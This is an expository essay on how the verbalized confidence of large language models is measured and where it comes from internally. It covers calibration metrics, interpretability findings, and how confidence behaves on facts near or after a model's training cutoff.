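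In real measurements too, confidence can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that got 28% of them right. After recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement. But its resolution was also about half as high, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated confidence never went above 50%. It stayed close to the overall accuracy.

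Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised squared error in its confidence.

### Which score to use

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, so calibration scores would penalise it even where it ranks answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

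I would be wrong to treat this as a purely statistical dispute, since the answer depends on who receives the number.

A developer with a few hundred labelled questions can correct the scale of a model's stated confidence, so for developers it matters most that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A person who reads "85%" in a chat window can't correct it and may well take it literally.

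AUROC alone also gives little indication of how many right answers a filter would discard. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. In the worked example, a user who rejects every answer below 90% confidence cuts the error rate from 42% to 10% and loses four of the 58 right answers. But that user can't get below 10%, because the six remaining errors have the same confidence as the 54 remaining right answers.

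### One AUROC for two kinds of question

The AUROC of 0.89 comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds of question. Every answer to a familiar question has 95% confidence, so every pair within that group is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. The same is true of the post-cutoff questions, where every answer has 85% confidence. The ratings differ between familiar and post-cutoff questions, but they don't distinguish the four correct post-cutoff answers from the other 36.

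The combined figure also changes with the mix of questions. If the test had 90 familiar questions and 10 post-cutoff ones, and the model's confidence and accuracy on each kind stayed the same, AUROC would be 0.74, even though the model would be no worse at judging its answers. A researcher who wants to know whether confidence predicts correctness on post-cutoff questions therefore has to calculate AUROC for those questions separately.

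Xia and colleagues showed a similar effect in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. One of their artificial confidence measures gave all ten answers to a question the same score, which was the chance of a right answer to that question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

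### When right answers are rare or impossible

Some of these scores are undefined when a model lacks the knowledge to get any answer right, as with questions about an invented person. AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to pair with the wrong ones, and so is any correlation between confidence and correctness. One of the formulas in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) divides by the number of right answers, which is zero in this case.

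ECE can still be computed when every answer is wrong, but it equals the average confidence because accuracy is zero in every group. Forty wrong answers at 85% give an ECE of 0.85, and forty at 5% give 0.05. The Brier score becomes the average of the squared confidences.

When a model gets only a few answers right, AUROC can be computed but is very imprecise. Four right answers out of 40 give an accuracy of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 23%. Each of those four answers also determines a quarter of the AUROC for the 40 questions. If the model gave 40 different confidence figures unrelated to correctness, AUROC would still fall between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of such tests. With 400 questions and the same accuracy, the range would shrink to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

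Ghosh and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on 16 questions but 0.33 on 12 others, and the researchers advised readers to treat the result as noise.

Abstentions pose a different problem because a reply that gives no answer is neither right nor wrong. Suppose the model in the example declined 30 of the 36 post-cutoff questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. ECE on the remaining 70 answers would be 0.11 instead of 0.33, even though the model's stated confidence in those answers had not changed. Declining those questions improves the model's choice of when to answer, but not its confidence ratings. Şenol and colleagues therefore calculate calibration only on unqualified answers and score restraint separately.

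### Why a low correlation can mislead

Another common summary is the correlation between confidence and correctness, r, or its square, R². R² is the share of the variation in right-or-wrong outcomes that a straight line based on confidence accounts for. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have an R² close to zero.

Let C be the confidence and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Under perfect calibration, the average of Y among answers with confidence C is C itself. It follows that the covariance of C and Y equals the variance of C, so:

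R² = Cov(C, Y)² / (Var(C) × Var(Y)) = Var(C) / Var(Y)

This quantity also equals resolution divided by uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) defines resolution as the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, which equals the variance of confidence if the model is calibrated.

R² can be low even when error rates differ by an amount many users would care about. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's ratings are spread evenly from 85% to 99%. The variance of the ratings is 0.14² / 12, or about 0.0016. Overall accuracy is 92%, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. Dividing the first variance by the second gives an R² of only about 0.02, although answers at the bottom of the range are wrong 15% of the time and answers at the top 1% of the time. AUROC for the same ratings is about 0.66.

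If the ratings of an equally well-calibrated model were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, R² would be 0.33. The second model's R² is higher because its questions vary more in difficulty, not because it is more honest or better calibrated.

The R² of 0.02 in the engineer's sports-league test could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated model or from one whose ratings are worthless. A high R² is ambiguous too. In the worked example, R² is 0.1536 / 0.2436, or 0.63, even though the model is 75 points too confident about later events and its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

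A low correlation is even harder to interpret when ratings crowd near the top of the scale, which is known as a ceiling effect. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models pass on questions, and gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under those rules, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence. Either the models chose badly or their stated confidence didn't reflect their doubts, and a correlation can't show which.

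### The same problem with eyewitnesses

Psychologists ran into this problem when they studied whether confident eyewitnesses are more likely to identify the right person. Early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.20, and several American courts came to treat confidence as a poor guide to accuracy. In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that the correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated, because the correlation also depends on how their confidence ratings are distributed.

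Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, describe an experiment in which the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify. But witnesses with 0 to 20% confidence were right 27% of the time, and those with 90 to 100% confidence were right 85% of the time. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, found in a meta-analysis that correlation and calibration were only weakly related.

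A low correlation sometimes does reflect a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. Olsson and Juslin found that people who had to recognise a voice were overconfident, and that their confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. In *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification*, witnesses were fairly well calibrated, but their confidence hardly separated right from wrong answers. Wixted and Wells limit their favourable conclusion to confidence that witnesses state at the first identification, in a fair line-up, before anyone has given them feedback.

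### Repeated questions and partial credit

Averaging outcomes can raise their correlation with confidence even when the confidence ratings don't change. In an invented example from Wixted and Wells, the confidence of 30 witnesses has an R² of 13% with their individual outcomes. Replacing those outcomes with the average accuracy at each of five confidence levels raises R² to 96%. Both figures are correct, but the 96% measures how closely the five averages follow a line, not how well confidence predicts whether a single answer is right.

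Averaging a model's results over several attempts at each question can also raise R². For the calibrated model with ratings from 85% to 99%, the R² between confidence and the share of right answers rises from 0.02 with one attempt per question to about 0.18 with ten, if the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all ten attempts at a question give the same result, R² stays at 0.02.

Repeating a question adds almost no information about whether confidence predicts correctness if the model gets it right every time or wrong every time. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of their training questions, 61% of the answers belonged to such questions. Ten attempts at each of 40 questions are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of 400 different questions.

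Averaging a model's stated confidence over repeated attempts at a question can also hide whether the model is more confident when it is right. Asked for the score of a match, a model might answer 1-0, which is right, with 90% confidence on one attempt, and 2-1, which is wrong, with 60% confidence on another. The average of 75% doesn't show this difference.

If a researcher gives partial credit, stated confidence is compared with the average mark instead of the share of answers that are fully right. Suppose the 40 post-cutoff questions in the worked example ask for the exact scores of finals, and 20 of the 36 wrong answers name the right winner. Giving half a point for the winner raises the average mark from 10% to 35% and lowers ECE from 0.33 to 0.23. The model looks better calibrated, but it is no better at judging whether the scores it predicts are right. A model that correctly reported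 a 10% chance of getting the exact score would look underconfident by 25 percentage points.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, as defined here, all require each answer to be labeled right or wrong. An answer about a football final might name the right winner but the wrong score. The researcher could count that answer as right, but then the prompt should have asked for confidence in the winner. The cleanest solution is to ask for one confidence figure for the winner and another for the exact score, and to grade each separately.

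## Where the stated number comes from inside the model

A model that replies "2-1, 70%" may have an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, which it converts into a number. Or it may write 70% because people often write such numbers when they talk about certainty, whatever the question. A number based on an internal signal could drop when the model lacks a fact, but there is little reason to expect that of a number that imitates how people write.

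Asking the model where the number came from won't reliably reveal its source. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, points out that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. The researchers inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and found that the models could sometimes detect and name them. Researchers who study confidence alter internal activity in similar ways, mostly in models anyone can download.

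### A signal stored just after the answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. These updates can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this restriction to test when a model computes its confidence. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order. Any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the request.

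The activations at the line break carry a signal that affects the model's confidence rating. Adding the typical difference in activations between high- and low-confidence questions at that position raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a question the model rated low into one it rated high also lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The rating fell further than when the copied activations came from another high-rated question.

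They then tested whether the model reassesses the answer when it gives the rating. When they prevented the last token before the rating from drawing on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing it, store the result at the line break and retrieve it for the rating. But most ratings stayed the same without that connection, so the model probably has other ways of producing them.

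The stored signal contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence still predicted correctness less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. They found broadly the same pattern on maths and multiple-choice questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

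### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether confidence affects what a model does. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, then answered them again with abstention as a fifth option. In all four models, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second.

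For the causal test, the researchers compared Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with those on 25 where the preference was weak. They then added the average difference to its activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence. In a statistical breakdown, a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

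The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how unlikely Gemma was to abstain, so the difference they added may represent a general tendency to answer as well as confidence. They also measured its effect on token probabilities, not on stated confidence. In a separate analysis, stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Stated confidence and token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

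A model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is inaccurate. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming it answered the rest as it had before, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, so it gave up many correct answers for a small gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA, whose questions are obscure but answerable, a probe that read Gemma's activations just before the answer had an AUROC of at most 0.59 for correctness, so those activations apparently held little information about which questions it would get right.

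### How a familiar name leads to a fabricated answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, including one that affects whether it answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude declines to answer by default. Patterns of activity that respond to familiar names inhibit this default, so when researchers activated those patterns, Claude answered questions about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

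VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal.

The same process could explain a confident wrong score for the 2026 World Cup final from a model with data up to 2024:

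1. The model's default is to decline.
2. "Spain", "Argentina" and "World Cup" appear in a vast number of training documents, so they activate the patterns for familiar names.
3. These patterns suppress the default, although they indicate only that the names are familiar, not that the model has the score.
4. The model has to write a score. Without a record of the match, it writes one that is common in football reports, such as 2-1.
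5. If the user asks for confidence, the model evaluates an answer that has the right form and fits the question, so the number may well be high.

Anthropic's examples of this mechanism involve people's names, so applying it to a football match is an extrapolation. The last step is also an inference, drawn from the work of Kumaran and colleagues, because Lindsey and colleagues studied whether Claude answered, not the confidence it stated. If the account is right, a half-familiar subject is riskier than a completely unknown one, because an unknown subject leaves in place the model's default of declining to answer.

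### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model may have a useful internal signal of whether it is right and still state a poor confidence number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each taking a weighted sum of the model's activations. One predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

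The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

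Perpendicular directions don't imply unrelated signals, however. If *u* and *v* are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the two probes' outputs is:

Cov(*u*·*x*, *v*·*x*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v*

Activations can vary together along *u* and *v* even when the two directions are perpendicular, so projections onto them can be strongly correlated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to perpendicular. The finding that *u* and *v* are close to perpendicular suggests that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence differently, but it doesn't show that one fails to track the other.

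Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt that asked only for confidence with one that asked for confidence and a solution. This time they calculated the directions from average differences in activations. The similarity between the directions was as high as 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and as low as −0.63 with the combined one. They call this reasoning contamination. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. Preparing to solve the problem might have.

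They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and adjusted the activations until the stated number was close to it. On a set of maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama. The probe was trained on questions with known answers, so the method's success on maths doesn't show that the probe would detect when the model lacks a fact.

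*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found an even larger gap in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 97.7% of the model's confidence ratings were at or near the maximum. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.837 for the best probe of the model's activations. Training can make a model's stated confidence reflect more of the information such a probe finds. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes this change in Llama 3 8B as a sharper conversion of late-layer activity into a number.

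### Habits from chat and from training text

Some of the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, before and after this training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, the training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probabilities by 0.13 on average. Putting the question in the chat format added another 0.03.

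The researchers then placed each of the four options, right or wrong, in either the model's reply or the user's message. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the option was in the model's reply, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. On a word scale, the difference averaged 27 points. An option's position in the conversation was therefore enough to raise confidence, even if the model had not chosen that option itself. A real internal signal may still contribute to the number, but position does not indicate whether an answer is right.

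Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of the stated confidence in the training data. They mainly used OLMo models, whose training data are public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the rating. They then compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to the model's parameters, to estimate how strongly each text had influenced the stated confidence. They counted a text as influential if its gradient was similar to that of the confidence reply.

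Xia and colleagues compared every text about the subject with every text about confidence to see which had more influence on the model's stated confidence. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the subject text had more influence by the number in which the confidence text did. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for OLMo-7B, but 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. In that model, the largest of the three, texts about the subject had more influence in only about 44% of the comparisons. For some questions, the most influential texts had nothing to do with the subject but contained words such as "confidence". The researchers suggest that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

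This is fairly weak evidence of imitation. The search relied on shared words, so it could miss relevant texts with different wording, and nobody retrained a model without the influential texts to see whether its ratings changed. The ratios also barely changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation (1.41 instead of 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, and 0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B). They consider this a sign of robustness, but it also means the measure is of little use for explaining why a model wrote 95% rather than 60%.

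### Reasoning before the rating

Podolak and Verma (2025) argue in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model has no usable confidence signal until it has written out some alternatives. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, and controlled how much it wrote before giving an answer and a confidence figure. If it was about to stop early, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 across all questions. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so reasoning improved the confidence ratings without supplying many new facts. Across all questions, a few hundred tokens lowered average confidence in wrong answers to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, so users would still see high confidence beside many wrong answers.

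Podolak and Verma then gave the chain of reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict DeepSeek's final answer. They used the spread of its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With the longest chains, this measure had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.85 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They concluded that the stated number may simply summarise the alternatives in the chain.

The experiment doesn't rule out a hidden signal. On factual questions, stated confidence was better than chance even without reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues manipulated such a signal in Gemma when it wrote no reasoning. A hidden signal might also lead a model to write down more alternatives when it is unsure. A second model could then detect the uncertainty in the text, even though it came from the hidden signal. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini also told it to include the correct answer among the options, so its score may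 have depended on more than the chain. The two measures correlated at only 0.57.

For the football final, reasoning could lower a model's confidence by showing that 1-0, 2-1 and 2-0 are all plausible, but it couldn't identify the right score.

### Confidence in rival answers

A model can also give high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) attributes this to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that has no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate chat, 60% to 1990.

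Researchers had Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and judge each answer separately. For each question, they added up the ten values of P(True), the probability of a "yes" verdict on a proposed answer, after discounting duplicates. If the probabilities were coherent, the total would be at most 1. The total tended to be higher for questions the model had got wrong, although it was close to zero for some of them.

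Their correction divides the confidence in the chosen answer by this total:

c′ = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the chosen answer, cᵢ is the confidence in rival answer i, and wᵢ is smaller if that rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the chosen answer. Suppose a model gives 70% to a score of 2-1, 60% to 1-0 and 50% to 2-0, each in a separate chat. These add up to 1.8, so the corrected confidence in 2-1 is 0.7 / 1.8, or 39%.

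On SimpleQA, the correction lowered the ECE of GPT-4.1's P(True) from 0.547 to 0.164 and raised its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729. A version that used stated numbers instead of token probabilities had an ECE of 0.213 and an AUROC of 0.607. Agreement among repeated answers ranked them better than either method, with an AUROC of 0.750. On obscure facts, comparing rival answers seems to work better for reducing excessive stated confidence than for identifying which answers are right. The comparison also can't expose a firm misconception, because a model that gives 95% to one wrong answer and almost nothing to its rivals appears perfectly coherent.

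### Which findings cover unfamiliar questions

Most studies of internal signals tested models on general knowledge or maths, where models get many questions right. Even familiar tests include some questions about facts that a given model lacks, but the studies mostly did not analyse those questions separately.

| Source | Questions used | Unfamiliar questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Trivia, multiple-choice knowledge, maths | Not tested separately |
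| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | SimpleQA with four options | Obscure facts |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Familiar and unfamiliar names | Yes, but for declining, not stated confidence |
| Miao and Ungar | Maths, trivia, general knowledge, misconceptions | Not tested separately |
| Cacioli | Trivia, multiple-choice knowledge | Not tested separately |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Mainly multiple-choice knowledge | Not tested separately |
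| Xia and colleagues | Five sets of factual questions | Some rare subjects |
| Podolak and Verma | Trivia, maths, SimpleQA | 40 obscure facts among 270 questions |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | Trivia, SimpleQA, biographies | Obscure facts |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Forecasts of news events | Yes |

The forecasting study is the most relevant to events after a training cutoff. It compared an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's stated confidence with estimates from a probe of its activations. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true only 70% of the time. But the two measures were almost equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.76.

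## Confidence on events after the training cutoff

A model's knowledge of events usually thins out over the months or years before its cutoff date. If the developer collected the training data a month after a match, the data contain only a month of coverage, while an older match also has season reviews, anniversary articles and encyclopaedia entries. A question about an event just before the cutoff can therefore be almost as hard for a model as one about an event just after it.

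### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

Three dates can describe when a model's knowledge ends: the training cutoff its developer states, the date the model outputs when a user asks for its cutoff, and the measured knowledge boundary, after which its accuracy on dated facts falls towards chance.

Two benchmarks look for this boundary in different ways. LLMLagBench, the set of news questions from Pęzik and colleagues, scores each answer from 0 to 2 and uses an algorithm to find dates at which the average score drops abruptly. FinDendro, a set of dated financial facts from Qian and colleagues, uses a threshold:

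T = C + ½ × (B − C)

B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, and C is the accuracy expected from chance, about 27%. The boundary is the last quarter in which the model's two-quarter average accuracy is above T. For a model that got 81% of the older facts right, T is 54%, so its accuracy might still be above chance after the boundary.

| Model | Stated by the developer | Given by the model | Measured on news | Measured on financial facts |
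|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Not tested | Third quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Drops in February and September 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | Drops in November 2024 and January 2025 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | Drops in February 2023 and December 2024 | Not tested |
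| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | Not tested |

The dates for GPT-5 are nearly the same, while those for GPT-OSS-120B span almost three years. For Llama 3.3 70B, the two benchmarks' dates differ by more than two years. The benchmarks define the boundary differently, but the kind of fact they test probably matters too. A model may well have learned the main news of 2022 without learning that year's monthly exchange rates. A boundary measured on one subject is therefore at best a rough estimate of the boundary on another.

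A model has no record of its own training. It can give the right cutoff if its developer supplied the date during training or in the prompt, but otherwise it has to infer the date from other text. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It may have picked up the date from documents about that model.

A model that places its training cutoff too early may state low confidence in facts it learned during training, while one that places it too late may state high confidence about events its training data doesn't cover.

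### Recalling an outcome and predicting it

A right answer about an event after the training cutoff doesn't show that the model had a record of it. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model without a record of the result has about an even chance of naming the winner. If it has no information favouring either player, it should report 50% confidence, and 0% would be as badly calibrated as 100%.

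Some outcomes justify much more confidence than that. In the months that Qian and colleagues sampled, the US Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged 78% of the time. A model with no data on a given month could reasonably assign a 78% probability to "unchanged", unless other information suggested a change.

A model can also seem to predict an event that it learned about in training. When researchers ask a model to forecast an event that has already happened, they can block search results from after the forecast date. But as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, blocking those results can't remove later information that the model picked up in training, so the forecast date has to follow the training cutoff.

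Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the chance, from 0 to 100, that a late-stage cancer trial had been completed. The main test used 675 trials whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. The prompts left out each trial's title and registry number, but when asked to identify the trials, the models gave the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them.

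The prompt also had to leave out the number of patients. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number with the number actually enrolled, which reveals the outcome. Without that figure, the AUROC for distinguishing completed trials from stopped ones was 0.90 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5 on the 675 trials.

On 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025, AUROC fell to 0.72 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.5. Claude's cutoff was six months later, so its training data could have included some of these outcomes. But its lead was only 0.01 on trials that ended between the two cutoffs, where recall would have helped it most, and 0.24 on trials that ended after both. The later group had only 43 trials, nine of which had stopped, so the size of that lead is very uncertain. Still, the forecasts seem to contain some real prediction, though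 much less than the scores on older trials suggest.

### Claims to know and not to know

FinDendro tests whether a model can tell which facts it has learned. Its 2,226 facts cover US economic statistics, the share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve decisions from 1999 to 2026. Qian and colleagues first asked each model to choose the right value from a list, such as 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% or 2.8% for US inflation in June 2023. In a separate prompt, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The option the model chose gave both its answer and a statement of whether it knew the value.

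A model can easily get many of these facts right without recalling them. For 47% of the numerical facts, it could choose correctly by repeating the previous month's value, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when measuring accuracy. For Federal Reserve decisions, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing "unchanged". After these controls, 1,340 facts remained, with chance accuracy near 27%.

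| Model | Controlled facts answered correctly | Facts it claimed to know | Accuracy where it claimed to know | Accuracy where it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know. Part of this difference arises because models know more about some periods and also claim to know more about them. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the difference for GPT-5 shrank from 34 percentage points to 18. The same-period difference was 39 points for GPT-4o, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6 for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B difference could be due to chance.

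The models' claims can also understate or overstate what they know. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but it guessed the right one, $55.51, from the options. The two Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was not far above chance.

Some of GPT-5's denials may fairly describe partial knowledge. For share prices, it chose the right value out of four 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. A model with only a rough memory of a price could pick it out of four values without being able to produce it unaided. The claims were binary, so a model that was 60% sure had to either overstate or understate its knowledge. Qian and colleagues caution that probabilistic or free-form statements may behave differently.

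GPT-5 labeled essentially all of the 231 controlled facts after its measured boundary "do not know" and got 33% of them right. This is a nearly ideal warning, because the "know" labels disappeared when accuracy dropped, but it does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If "know" counts as high confidence and "do not know" as low, the published figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.70 before the boundary and 0.50 after it, where almost all the answers have the same label.

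The 33% accuracy is slightly above chance. GPT-5 may have extrapolated some trends, or it may have learned a few facts from after the boundary, because the boundary lies where accuracy has fallen only halfway. For these multiple-choice questions, confidence of about 33% would have been better calibrated than zero.

Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence failed to signal its drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell below the threshold after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. It claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts from after its boundary. The gap stayed at six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds. For GPT-4o, the same change widened the gap from one quarter to six, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

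The wording of a prompt can change how often a model claims to know the answer already, with little effect on its accuracy. Qian and colleagues asked the models to predict each value, with and without an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. The instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 still had the facts but mostly presented them as predictions. So if a model denies knowing a fact under such an instruction, that is no evidence that it lacks the fact.

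### Declining to answer

A model can signal doubt without stating a confidence level by declining to answer. LLMLagBench measured how often models refused or evaded questions about events after the date of their last drop in accuracy. The rate ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from Google. OpenAI's models differed almost as much, with GPT-4o at 99% and GPT-OSS-20B at 28%. All the models had the same prompt, so differences in training probably explain much of the range.

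Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less likely to decline questions about events after the boundary and more likely to fabricate answers. The Gemma 3 family fits this pattern, with the 27-billion-parameter version declining 46% of the time. But Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, declined 92% of the later questions, so the pattern is not general. Ministral also declined 80% of the questions overall, so its refusals are weak evidence that an event is too recent. Grok 4's refusals are stronger evidence, because its refusal rate rose from 6.5% before the boundary to 77% after it.

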